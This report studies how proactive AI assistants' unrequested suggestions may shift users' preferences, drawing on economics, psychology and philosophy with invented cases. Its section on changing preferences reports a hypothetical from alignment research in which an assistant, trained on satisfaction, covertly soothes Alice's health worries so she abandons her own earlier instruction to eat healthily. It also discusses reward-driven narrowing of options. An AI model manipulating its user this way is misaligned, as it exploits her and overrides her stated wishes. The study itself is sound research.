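# Unrequested suggestions from AI assistants and their effect on what users want

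## How assistants came to make suggestions nobody asked for

An unrequested proposal is a suggestion, item or plan that a system offers a user who did not ask for it. Recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, songs, posts or products a person sees, have made such proposals for decades. Since 2025, proactive assistants, which are AI assistants that start interactions or tasks without waiting for a request, have begun to make them too. Proposals from either kind of system can show people something they are glad to have found. They can also shift what people want toward what the system can easily predict or what its designers reward it for. An outside observer can find it hard to tell these two effects apart.

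OpenAI now sells proactive assistants called Dots, which "find ways to help before you ask", according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The company launched them in September 2026 for subscribers who pay 100 dollars a month, and extended them to the 20-dollar Plus plan on 2 December, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Given access to the right accounts, a dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things. OpenAI's own examples are mostly domestic. In one, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter and long-standing sceptic about agents, says she opened the Dots tab on her phone, typed nothing, and was amazed by the notifications that followed.

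Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched its AI agent Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September, as Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* advertises unprompted suggestions, some based on a detail the person mentioned only once, and gives a dinner party menu as an example. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), dated 21 October, opened a waitlist for a proactive agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Duet focuses on work. It provides a short brief each morning and watches the user's messages for anything that needs attention, according to Dotson's *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (2026).

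The forerunner was ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Each night it researched topics drawn from the user's chats, memory and feedback, and in the morning it showed the results as cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) makes the basic case for such products, which is that a chatbot that only answers questions is "limited by what you know to ask for". One student who tested Pulse had been asking ChatGPT how to arrange his leave during a grant period in Taiwan. The next day, a card advised him to plan his breaks around when train tickets go on sale, and he told OpenAI that he would never have looked for this himself. His testimonial shows that Pulse can make such finds, but because OpenAI selected it, it isn't evidence of how often they happen.

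OpenAI later announced that it was retiring Pulse. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, directs users to scheduled tasks instead and recommends that they ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions they might find useful or interesting. Someone who does this, or who switches on a dot, has requested a service but not the particular proposals it makes. "Unrequested" has that narrower sense throughout this report.

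### The loop that feeds and assistants share

Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, a newsletter column on the launch, described the product as "a new feed to scroll". OpenAI had tried to avoid that impression by showing a finite set of cards each day and removing each card after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. Still, a proactive assistant runs the same loop as a social media feed, and the products above illustrate each step.

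The system first decides whether to intervene at all. A feed has little to decide, since the user has opened the app and the screen needs filling, but an assistant has to choose when to intervene. In October 2026 OpenAI began to let dots send users text messages with updates "that may be relevant", according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and a text message interrupts whatever the person was doing. It is easy to make mistakes at this step, and Dotson notes that the early version of Duet may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent.

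Next the system selects context about the user. A feed relies mostly on past behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time. OpenAI says Pulse drew on saved memories, thumbs up or down on earlier cards, direct requests, any apps the user had connected, and current news. These apps could include email and a calendar, so the assistant might work from material that few feeds had.

The system then generates candidates and ranks them. A feed draws its candidates from a catalogue. A model estimates how likely the user is to click on each item or keep watching it, and the system sorts the items by that estimate, usually with some adjustment for variety. An assistant built on a language model can also compose candidates that aren't in any catalogue, such as a plan for Saturday that combines a market, a friend's free afternoon and a train. OpenAI wrote that Pulse included topics adjacent to those the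 user had already explored, to balance personalization with discovery. The company therefore decides how unfamiliar a suggestion can be.

The system shows the user the top suggestion, or the top few, and logs whether the user opened, ignored, or accepted each one or gave it a thumbs down. The log can then change later suggestions in two ways. The quick way is to store the user's response as further context. Google's comparable morning digest works like this from the user's point of view; Google's *Daily Brief* says that the next brief will adapt to feedback immediately. The slow way is retraining, in which engineers use the logs of many users to change the model itself. If a person had left the relevant setting on, OpenAI used the Pulse interactions that entered their conversation history to improve ChatGPT.

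The log records how the user responded to the items the system showed, but not how the same user would have responded to the candidates it ranked lower. The system therefore predicts responses well for the kinds of item it shows often, but can only guess at responses to kinds it never shows. Ranking by predicted acceptance will tend to keep those kinds from being shown.

### What an assistant adds to the loop

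Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a paper on the security of proactive agents, give a compact description of an ordinary proposal by such an agent. In simplified notation it reads:

$$(c, r, s) = \pi(G, X, Z)$$

The agent $\pi$ takes as input the task $G$ that the user has delegated, the public facts $X$ about the candidates, and the private context $Z$ that it has retrieved about the user. It returns $c$, which is the recommended candidate or an abstention if it recommends nothing. It also returns a rationale $r$ written for this particular user and, optionally, an offer $s$ of follow-up help, such as preparing a checklist.

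A conventional feed stops at $c$, though it may add a stock line ("because you watched"). The assistant also composes an argument from the user's own circumstances. Products such as Muse and Dots also carry out the proposal, usually after the user has approved sensitive steps such as a purchase. According to Meta, Muse can fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf.

Both additions can serve the user well. A good reason lets the person judge an unfamiliar option quickly, and help with the booking removes a chore that would have stopped them from acting on a good idea. But the additions also change what an acceptance means. Someone who taps a film in a feed is responding to its title and picture, while someone who accepts an assistant's proposal is also responding to the argument for it and the effort saved. The log may show only a "yes" to all of these together.

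### Policy, reward and horizon

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A feed's action is to show a list of items, while a proactive assistant's action is to make a proposal or stay silent. A crude policy, for example, would be to propose whatever the user accepted most often last month whenever they have a free evening. A modern assistant's policy is contained in a model with a vast number of adjustable values, and training is the process of adjusting them.

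Training requires a measure of success. In reinforcement learning this is the reward, a number the system receives after it acts. Designers might set it at 1 if the user accepts a proposal, 0 if the user ignores it and −1 for a thumbs down. The system tries actions, records the reward that follows each, and shifts its policy so that actions with higher rewards become more likely in similar situations. It gets feedback only on the proposals it makes, not on which proposal would have been best, so to learn about anything new it must sometimes explore by proposing items whose reception is uncertain. Many recommender systems skip reinforcement learning and rank items by a prediction trained on old logs. They still have a policy, and the choice of what to predict shapes it as the reward does in reinforcement learning.

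Designers would like to reward value to the user, but they can't measure it directly. They usually rely on engagement instead, treating measured use, such as clicks, viewing time or accepted suggestions, as a sign of value. On its help page about the retirement of Pulse, OpenAI reported strong engagement with tasks and concluded that people value a dedicated place for proactive work. That may be right, but it assumes that people value what they use, a useful assumption that fails often enough to cause trouble. The page also lists the signals that fed Pulse but doesn't name any quantity that training was meant to maximize, so it would be wrong to assume that OpenAI trained Pulse to collect acceptances. The example of Mina below makes that assumption about an invented assistant.

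The last term is the optimization horizon: how many future steps of reward a system is trained to take into account. If $R_1$ is the reward for the next proposal, $R_2$ the reward for the one after it, and so on, a common way to write the total is

$$V = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next response counts, and engineers call such a system myopic. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the weights add up to 10, so the system looks roughly ten steps ahead; with $\gamma = 0.99$ it looks about a hundred steps ahead. Designers can also count a fixed number of steps equally and ignore the rest.

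Which policy is best can depend on how far ahead an assistant is trained to look. Suppose an assistant can send a user three notifications every evening. She accepts 1.5 of them on average, but after ten evenings she loses patience and mutes it for good. If it sends one notification an evening instead, she accepts 70 per cent of them and never mutes it. Sending three gets more acceptances over a single evening, 1.5 against 0.7. But it gets only 15 in total before she mutes the assistant, while sending one passes that figure on the twenty-second evening and reaches 21 after thirty. The assistant will therefore learn to send three notifications an evening if it is trained to look one evening ahead, but only one if it is trained to look a month ahead.

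A longer horizon can make an assistant more considerate. It also gives weight to what the user will accept next month, which the assistant's own proposals may influence.

### Two histories of Mina's evenings

Mina, an invented user, works long days in an office and lets a proactive assistant plan her evenings. It can read her calendar and messages, and it remembers what she did on earlier evenings. Each afternoon it makes one proposal, which she accepts or declines with a tap. Its reward is 1 if she accepts and 0 otherwise. In January it makes 30 proposals and she accepts 12, or 40 per cent.

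In history A, the assistant proposes a contemporary dance performance one Thursday in February. Mina has never searched for anything like it and would not have known what to type. The assistant explains that the music is by a composer she plays while cooking, the theatre is on her way home, and someone has returned a cheap ticket. She accepts, and the assistant buys the ticket and moves a phone call. She comes home excited. Over the spring she accepts a second performance, an open rehearsal and a trial lesson. By June she attends a beginners' class twice a week and accepts most of the dance-related suggestions the assistant makes. That month she accepts 21 of 30 proposals.

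In history B, the assistant has an early success with a Scandinavian crime series. Someone who has watched six episodes will probably watch a seventh, so the assistant proposes another, and each acceptance makes it a little more confident about proposing similar series. Mina accepts concerts and dinners with friends less consistently, so the assistant ranks them lower. It gives reasons here too, such as that she has had a tiring day and the episode lasts only 48 minutes. No single evening looks odd, but by June crime series take up five evenings a week. In January Mina would have named several other things she liked to do after work, but now she seldom thinks of them. She accepts 21 of 30 proposals in June.

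The acceptance rate has climbed from 40 to 70 per cent in both histories, so the reward is the same, and training on the reward alone would reinforce both policies equally. Other measures of engagement may not distinguish them either. Mina might give as many thumbs up in B as in A, and an evening of television can last as long as an evening of dance.

Ranking dance above television doesn't settle the question either. Perhaps Mina had wanted quiet evenings for years and never managed to protect them, in which case the assistant in B helped her. Perhaps the assistant in A gave so many well-chosen reasons, and made booking so easy, that she took up dance without really deciding to. The log would look the same whether or not either of these was true. What would we need to know about Mina, beyond what she accepted, to tell whether her assistant helped her discover something she wanted or taught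 her to want what it could easily supply?

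## What counts as a change of preference

The log of suggestions Mina accepted isn't enough to show that her assistant changed what she wants, let alone that it taught her to want something. A preference is a disposition to rank some options above others, such as a dance class above an evening of television. Nobody observes this disposition directly. Designers infer it from people's choices, and researchers may also ask people about it. But people's choices can change greatly from one month to the next while their rankings stay the same.

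Suppose that in history A the assistant proposes dance on ten evenings in March and ten in June. Mina accepts one or two of these proposals in March and seven or eight in June, so dance goes from about 5 per cent of her evenings to about 25 per cent. The number of proposals can't explain the increase, because it stayed the same, but at least four other explanations fit.

Mina's options may have changed. In March, she needed half an hour to arrange going to a class. Since April, the assistant has reserved the place and moved her late meetings, so she now needs only one tap. Her preferences are the same, but the class has become a better option.

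Or she may have long wanted an evening like this and not known that she could have one. In March she believed that the class was for people who had danced since childhood, and at the trial lesson she found out that it wasn't.

She may also have had no preference about dance in March. If a friend had asked her to rank it against a concert, she would have given some answer, and perhaps the opposite answer a week later. In that case, going to classes gave her a settled view. Psychologists call this preference construction.

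The remaining explanation is a change in taste itself. Mina danced as a girl, knew what a class involved, and preferred to stay in. By June she preferred to dance, although her options and knowledge were the same.

In all four cases the log contains the same proposals and taps. To call any of these an induced preference change, we would also have to know that Mina's preferences would not have changed this way without the assistant. A change can count as induced whether or not it is good for her.

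### Do tastes change at all?

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to do without changes of taste altogether. They treat a household as a small factory that combines purchases, time and skill to produce what it really wants. Their main example is music. Slightly simplified, the appreciation $M_j$ that a listener gets in period $j$ is

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

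where $t_j$ is the time spent on music, $E_j$ is education, and $S_j$ is the skill that past listening has built up, which they call consumption capital. As $S_j$ grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so appreciation gets cheaper and the listener consumes more of it. If an hour of dance gives Mina one unit of enjoyment in March and three in June, the cost of a unit has dropped from 60 minutes to 20. She dances more for the same reason that people buy more fruit when the price falls.

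The same reasoning covers habits that become less rewarding with repetition. Past heroin use reduces the euphoria from each dose, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. A user who wants nearly as much euphoria however much heroin it takes will then use more heroin and still get less euphoria. Crime series could work like this in history B, if each one relaxes Mina a little less than the last and she badly needs to relax. Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a supply of knowledge, "real or fancied", that makes a product seem to yield more without changing tastes. By their account, the reasons an assistant gives for its suggestions would do the same, even when they mislead.

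Proponents of this theory say that it cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. In Mina's case they would look for a price, a skill or a piece of knowledge that changed between March and June, and if they found none they would keep looking. A critic writing in Mises Daily objected that they had defined changes of taste out of existence by relabeling them as changes in consumption capital. The objection is fair if the theory is meant as a discovery about people. The theory is more useful as a research habit, because researchers who follow it check for changes in skill and price first. It is also less reassuring than it might seem, because an assistant that decides which skills Mina builds up has a large influence on how she will spend her evenings, whether or not we call the result a change of preference.

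Stigler and Becker assume that Mina already has a ranking. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have none until somebody asks. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had earlier offered players in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players who had to choose between them split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among players who had chosen the first bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the second.

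Slovic explains that people who name a price start from the sum they could win and adjust it imprecisely, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment to discredit it, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, the players may have learned a stable ranking from the market, so this result doesn't show that they had one all along.

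Different answers to equivalent questions are therefore evidence that preferences are constructed. Users say yes or no to an assistant's single proposal, compare the options in a menu, and give a rating with a thumbs-up button. If the assistant's designers change the format between March and June, they may mistake the effect of the new question for a change of preference. A later book of the same title, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), adds time pressure, framing and reference points to the influences on the answer.

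People can build a preference by acting as well as by being asked. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences*, argue that people look back at what they have done, conclude that they must have liked it, and act on that conclusion, a process they call self-herding. In one experiment they review, participants turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would pay it for various products, and then bid for the products in an auction. People with higher numbers bid more for wine. Their later bids were higher for better bottles than for worse ones, so they looked like buyers with settled tastes even though their starting point was arbitrary. Mina went to her first performance because someone had returned a cheap ticket. By June she may be reasoning that a person who goes dancing twice a week must love it. Ariely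 and Norton leave open whether past actions change the enjoyment itself or only the person's estimate of it.

Supporting their view requires evidence that an early action unrelated to liking can still shift later choices. Many older experiments only compared people's ratings before and after a choice. Chen and Risen pointed out that someone who picks one of two items she rated equal probably liked it slightly more all along, so her second ratings would drift apart even if choosing had no effect. To avoid this problem, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then handed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. People who believed this picked that face more often in a second round and later rated it as more attractive. A hidden liking can't easily explain this, because they had turned the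 face down the first time. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a review of research on changing preferences, report that choosing changes preferences mostly where the initial ones are weak or uncertain. This makes self-herding a more plausible explanation of how Mina came to like something new than of how she might reverse a firm dislike.

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, go further and model people as choosing their preferences. A person in their model adopts a worldview, which shapes how she judges her experiences. Before adopting a new one she judges the life $x$ that would go with it by two standards, her current worldview $a$ and the new worldview $b$. In simplified notation, Bernheim and colleagues write the value as

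$$V = \lambda\, U(a, x) + (1-\lambda)\, U(b, x)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the current worldview. The lower it is, the more flexible the person.

Suppose Mina values an evening at a concert at 6 and an evening of crime series at 3, but would value the series at 8 if she became a devoted fan. Keeping her current tastes and going to concerts gives her 6. Becoming a fan gives her $3\lambda + 8(1-\lambda) = 8 - 5\lambda$, which is more than 6 only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4. If the assistant stops suggesting concerts, she has to find them herself, and the effort lowers their value to 4. Becoming a fan is then better for any $\lambda$ below 0.8. A change in her options can therefore make it worthwhile to change her tastes, so the four explanations can also work together.

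If this theory is right, people who expect to be stuck with an option should start to like it in advance, and flexible people should do so more readily. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) bases its simulated users on an adapted version of the model. These users expect the next feed to resemble the current one and drift toward preferences that such a feed would satisfy. The simulation shows what would follow if people behaved this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

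Part of the disagreement arises because researchers study different layers of preference. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Mina may have wanted company and exercise for years and found a new way to get them. If so, her ranking of activities has changed but her goals haven't. Stigler and Becker look for stability in what people ultimately want from their purchases, while Slovic studied gamblers pricing two bets they had just seen, so both could be right about what they studied.

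### Three tests and what they leave open

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from the person's actual interests. The five conditions they list as tending to make the two differ are passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that play out over time. At least two or three of these hold when Mina taps yes to an unfamiliar evening that the assistant has argued for. The remedies they discuss include active decisions, informed preferences and the choices people settle on with experience, and similar ideas can help in Mina's case.

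For an equal menu, researchers would give her the same list of evenings in March and in June, with the same prices, the same effort to book and no recommendation. For a choice after full information, they would tell her in March everything that she would otherwise learn about the options by June, and then let her choose. For the withdrawal test, they would switch off the assistant's suggestions and help after June and check whether she keeps dancing. If only one explanation is true, these are the results to expect:

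| Explanation | Equal menu, March and June | Full information in March | Suggestions withdrawn after June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better offer from the assistant | Same choices both times | Dance stays rare | Dance falls back |
| Changed belief | Dance gains | Dance rises at once | Dance continues |
| Constructed preference | Dance gains | Dance stays rare, or answers waver | Dance continues |
| Changed taste | Dance gains | Dance stays rare | Dance continues |

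The equal menu is good at detecting a change in the offer, but if dance gains, any of the other three explanations may be true. The menus are also less equal than they look. By June Mina can dance, so in Stigler and Becker's terms the effective price of the class is lower for her than it was in March, whatever the school charges. And if Slovic is right, the layout of the list will influence what she picks from it.

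Full information is harder to arrange. Researchers can't repeat Mina's March, so they would need two groups of similar people and would inform only one. Words also can't convey some of what she learned, such as what it is like to get a sequence of steps right for the first time. Researchers could let her try a class to give her this knowledge, but the class may also build the preference. So if the informed group takes up dance, belief is probably the explanation, but if it doesn't, the reason could still be that its members lack knowledge that only comes from dancing.

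The withdrawal test is the most tempting of the three because a product can run it by switching off the suggestions, but either result has more than one explanation. If Mina stops dancing, her preference may have depended on constant prompting, or she may love dance as much as ever and hate booking it. If she carries on, her taste may have changed lastingly, or she may still be using what she learned from the assistant, such as that the class suits beginners. She could also keep going without any change in her preferences because she has paid until December or because a dance school opened next to her office in May.

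Persistence doesn't show that the assistant caused the change, either. Showing that requires a baseline, which is how her preferences would have developed without the assistant. One could estimate it from a group of similar people who don't have the assistant. In their simulations, Carroll and colleagues approximated having no recommender by using one that shows random items.

None of the three tests reliably separates a constructed preference from a changed taste. That would take evidence of how Mina judged dance in March. If her choices, prices and ratings all put dance near the bottom then and near the top in June, with her options and beliefs unchanged, her taste has changed. If they were inconsistent with one another in March, she probably had no settled preference to change. Asking her so many questions might itself push her to form a view, so it would be wise to leave some participants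 unquestioned for comparison.

### Inferring preferences from clicks

On an ordinary evening an assistant has only its log, and a model that infers preferences from the log needs a rule linking what people prefer to what they choose. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one, the conditional logit model. For a choice between dance and one alternative it gives the odds

$$\frac{P(\text{dance})}{P(\text{other})} = \frac{m_d}{m_o}\, e^{\beta(u_d - u_o)}$$

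Here $m_d$ and $m_o$ are the two options' shares of the menu, and $u_d$ and $u_o$ are their values to the user. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks what she values more. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random from the menu, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always picks the better option.

For simplicity, we can treat each of Mina's evenings as such a choice, with both options equally prominent. The odds of dance go from 1 to 19 in March to 1 to 3 in June. In a model with $\beta$ fixed at 1, $u_d - u_o$ is −2.94 in March and −1.10 in June, so dance appears to have gained 1.84 points in value. But the odds would be the same if Mina's values hadn't changed and she was so tired by June that she chose carelessly, with her $\beta$ dropping from 1 to 0.37. They would also be the same if her values and $\beta$ hadn't changed but dance had come to take up about six times as much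 of the menu relative to the alternative, and the model didn't include this. In both cases the estimate shows a change of taste that never happened. An assistant that acts on this error will suggest more dance to Mina, and her next answers will depend partly on those suggestions.

It would be better to learn the rule from the data than to assume it, but Carroll and colleagues explain why this is hard. Preferences are hidden, how they change is unknown, and the rule is the only link between them and the clicks. The established algorithm they consider for learning all of this together requires that hidden states change linearly and that the number of hidden dimensions is known. They expect that real users' hidden states won't change linearly and that designers won't know the number of dimensions. Even with the right rule, they note, different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly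 the same choices.

They also tested the effect of a wrong rule by giving their model false values of $\beta$ for the simulated users. Its estimates of preferences stayed close to those of an ideal calculation based on how the users' preferences really changed, though larger errors made the results worse. A wrong rule also tended to predict new choices less accurately, so designers could look for inaccurate predictions in real data as a warning sign.

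The sign wouldn't help with the numbers above, because Mina would choose dance equally often whether she was tired or had come to love it, so both accounts predict her choices equally well. Her other choices might help, because general tiredness should also make her less consistent when choosing between concerts and dinners, whereas a new love of dance need not. Researchers can check inferred preferences against the true ones for simulated users, but they can't do this for Mina. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that what they call a preference, which is whatever drives the choice of the moment, doesn't readily capture what a person wants in the long term.

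## When a changed preference is still the user's own

Even if researchers had shown that Mina's assistant induced her taste for dance, that alone would not mean the assistant had done something wrong. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and people often thank them for it. To decide whether the assistant did wrong, we need to know whether the new preference is still Mina's own, and philosophers disagree about how to tell.

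*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. In time Alice eats fast food routinely, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. Her earlier self might have been horrified and called this manipulation. Although Alice eventually asked for the fast food, she never asked for the reassurance that made her comfortable with it.

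### The argument from later approval

The obvious defence of Alice's assistant is that she is glad of what it did. For an unrequested proposal in general, the argument goes like this:

1. If the user accepts the proposal, she will later be glad that she did.
2. Her later preference will be reasonable and won't depend on misleading evidence.
3. If she will reasonably prefer something later, when she is at least as well placed to judge it, she should prefer it now.
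4. So she should now prefer to accept the proposal.
5. An assistant is justified in proposing what the user should prefer.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the first four steps as a way for people to make their own decisions. This reasoning often works. One evening she was choosing between working on her paper and going to a film, realized she would be glad the next day if she worked, and rightly took this as a reason to work. Premise 2 excludes cases such as a drug that warps someone's perceptions so badly that she makes terrible choices and is happy with them. Alice's case may be like this if her assistant understated the risks. But the assistant could also have soothed her with true statements, for example by telling her every evening that one burger does little harm.

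Harman rejects premise 3. The premise seems plausible because a similar principle seems to hold for beliefs: if you knew you would believe something tomorrow on better evidence, you should believe it today. She replies that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, while what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and that changes. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love the child and reasonably be glad that it exists. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so her future gladness gives her no reason to conceive, and she would do better to wait.

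The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. The same reasoning would therefore support both conceiving now and waiting. Similarly, if Alice's assistant had taught her to love vegetables instead, she would probably have been glad of that too, so her approval can't show which the assistant should have done.

Later approval is still some evidence that a suggestion helped. On Harman's account, the reasoning works when being glad later is a sign that the choice was better in the ways the person should care about when she makes it. Finishing the paper mattered to Harman on both days. If an assistant finds Mina a cheaper train to a city she was going to anyway, her thanks are good evidence that it helped, because the suggestion didn't change what she wanted from the journey. Alice's contentment is much weaker evidence, because the assistant helped to produce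 the standard she now uses to judge the outcome.

Premise 5 is also doubtful. Some people would rather choose badly by themselves than choose well under someone else's influence. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) therefore recommends asking people whether they are glad that someone influenced them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice.

### Asking before and asking after

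One alternative is to require prior endorsement, meaning that the user approves of the change before it happens. Alice's case is the best argument for this. She foresaw that she would be tempted and gave her instructions before the assistant had a chance to influence her, so she was still judging by her own standards.

People can be wrong about what they will want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will find that he hates the life. He approved in advance, but it would be cruel to keep pushing him to write. They also describe Charlie, who already endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that kept to his initial standards would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise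 have come to question them.

Retrospective endorsement, or approval after the change, works as a test when the user couldn't have judged the change beforehand. The student who learned from ChatGPT Pulse to plan his leave around train tickets could approve of the suggestion only after seeing it. Alice's case is the counterexample to relying on retrospective endorsement.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a more demanding version in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented, for example by listing the healthy dishes first, without removing any of them. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In Pettigrew's paraphrase, a nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it afterwards under ideal conditions, with plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational thinking. If Alice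 would change her mind after seeing her blood tests, being content now isn't enough to make the nudge legitimate.

The test works best in two of the three kinds of case that Sunstein (2017) distinguishes in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. In one, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps satisfy them. In another, people struggle with self-control and the nudge helps them overcome the problem, as Alice originally asked her assistant to do. The remaining kind covers people who would be content with the results of several different nudges, or whose later preferences come from the nudge itself. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. If she would be equally happy with an expensive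 plan after being enrolled in that one, we can't use her judgment to decide which plan to give her. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, concede that the test is indeterminate for life-changing decisions for this reason, and suggest that considering people's welfare might settle some of them.

Critics have also asked what the phrase means. The economist Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of it, and that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. Pettigrew points out that defining the ideal conditions requires a theory of rationality. Suppose Alice knows the risks but cares much more about dinner tonight than about her health at seventy. The Alice her assistant's designers imagine will probably object to the fast food if they treat this preference as a bias and remove it, and will probably approve if they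 don't. Pettigrew thinks they should nearly always use the person's own idea of what is rational.

### Discoveries that nobody could approve in advance

Requiring prior endorsement protects Alice, but it would also prevent many changes that people value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that change people in two ways. People learn what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and their core preferences or life goals change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Transformative Experience"). Falling in love for the first time does both. If Mina had to approve of her future love of dance before her first performance, she would have to judge something she could hardly imagine.

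There may also be no moment at which to ask her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love can transform people gradually. In its example, neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but decades later the person has changed in ways she couldn't have imagined. Similarly, no single proposal from Mina's assistant amounts to "become a dancer" in history A or "give up your other evenings" in history B.

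Other people's reports could help. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that even if a woman can't imagine motherhood, she can decide about it rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. An assistant could likewise tell Mina what other beginners thought of the class. Harman discusses the objection that parents' reports may be unreliable because parents are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. Beginners who stayed with dance may be similarly biased by having come to love it, and those who left may not be available to ask.

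The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a different answer in *Aspiration* (2018). People often work toward values they don't yet have. A student who doesn't much enjoy classical music may take a class in it because she suspects there is something there to love and wants to learn to hear it. Callard argues that this is rational. The student has a partial grasp of the value, knows it is partial, and expects to understand her reasons better later. She can't endorse the finished preference in advance, but she can endorse trying to acquire it, and her own effort helps produce the change.

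Mina may have been aspiring in this sense when she took the trial lesson. That depends on whether she went because the performance had shown her something she wanted to understand, or because the assistant had already booked it. Alice could have been aspiring too, if she had told her assistant that she wanted to be less anxious about food. Some reassurance would then have helped her become the person she was trying to be. But in Carroll and colleagues' account, she asked for the opposite kind of help.

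### Wanting to want it, and how the want arose

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers another way to decide which desires are a person's own. People have desires about their desires. One addict wants the drug but wishes that a different desire would move him, while another is happy to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict's will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants to have. The test explains why people can follow a desire every day and still feel that it isn't theirs. If Alice ate fast food while wishing that she didn't want it, the desire wouldn't count as her own and couldn't excuse her assistant's suggestions.

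But soothing can change the higher desire as well. By the end, Alice may no longer want to be someone who wants salad. We could then ask whether she wants to have this relaxed attitude, but the assistant may have influenced that too, and there is no obvious place to stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George answered that most changes affect only first-order preferences, so people can usually still judge them by their unchanged higher-order preferences. That may be true of a craving for crisps, but it is less likely to be true when an assistant talks with Alice every day about how she feels about her health.

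Other philosophers look at how the preference came about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning that his wants have adjusted to what he can get without his intending it. Elster contrasts this with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. If Mina stops caring about concerts and dinners in history B because they seldom appear any more, her preference has adapted to the options the assistant presents.

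Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum apply a related idea to technology in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion gives people reasons openly, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, but manipulated people don't realize how someone is influencing them. A true statement can be manipulative under this definition, for example if Alice's assistant chooses it for its effect on her anxiety. A rough test is whether Alice would still find the assistant's reassurance convincing if it explained that it reassures her because this raises its measure of her satisfaction.

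The main advantage of a test based on process is that it can apply even when the user approves at every stage. But it can also exclude too many preferences. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer explains the worry that nudges undermine people's ability to reason well by triggering their tendency to decide by rules of thumb. A cafeteria that lists salad first also triggers this tendency, yet many of its customers want to be healthy and would be grateful. People also fall in love, or learn to like their family's cooking, without much reasoning, and we don't usually say that these preferences belong to someone else.

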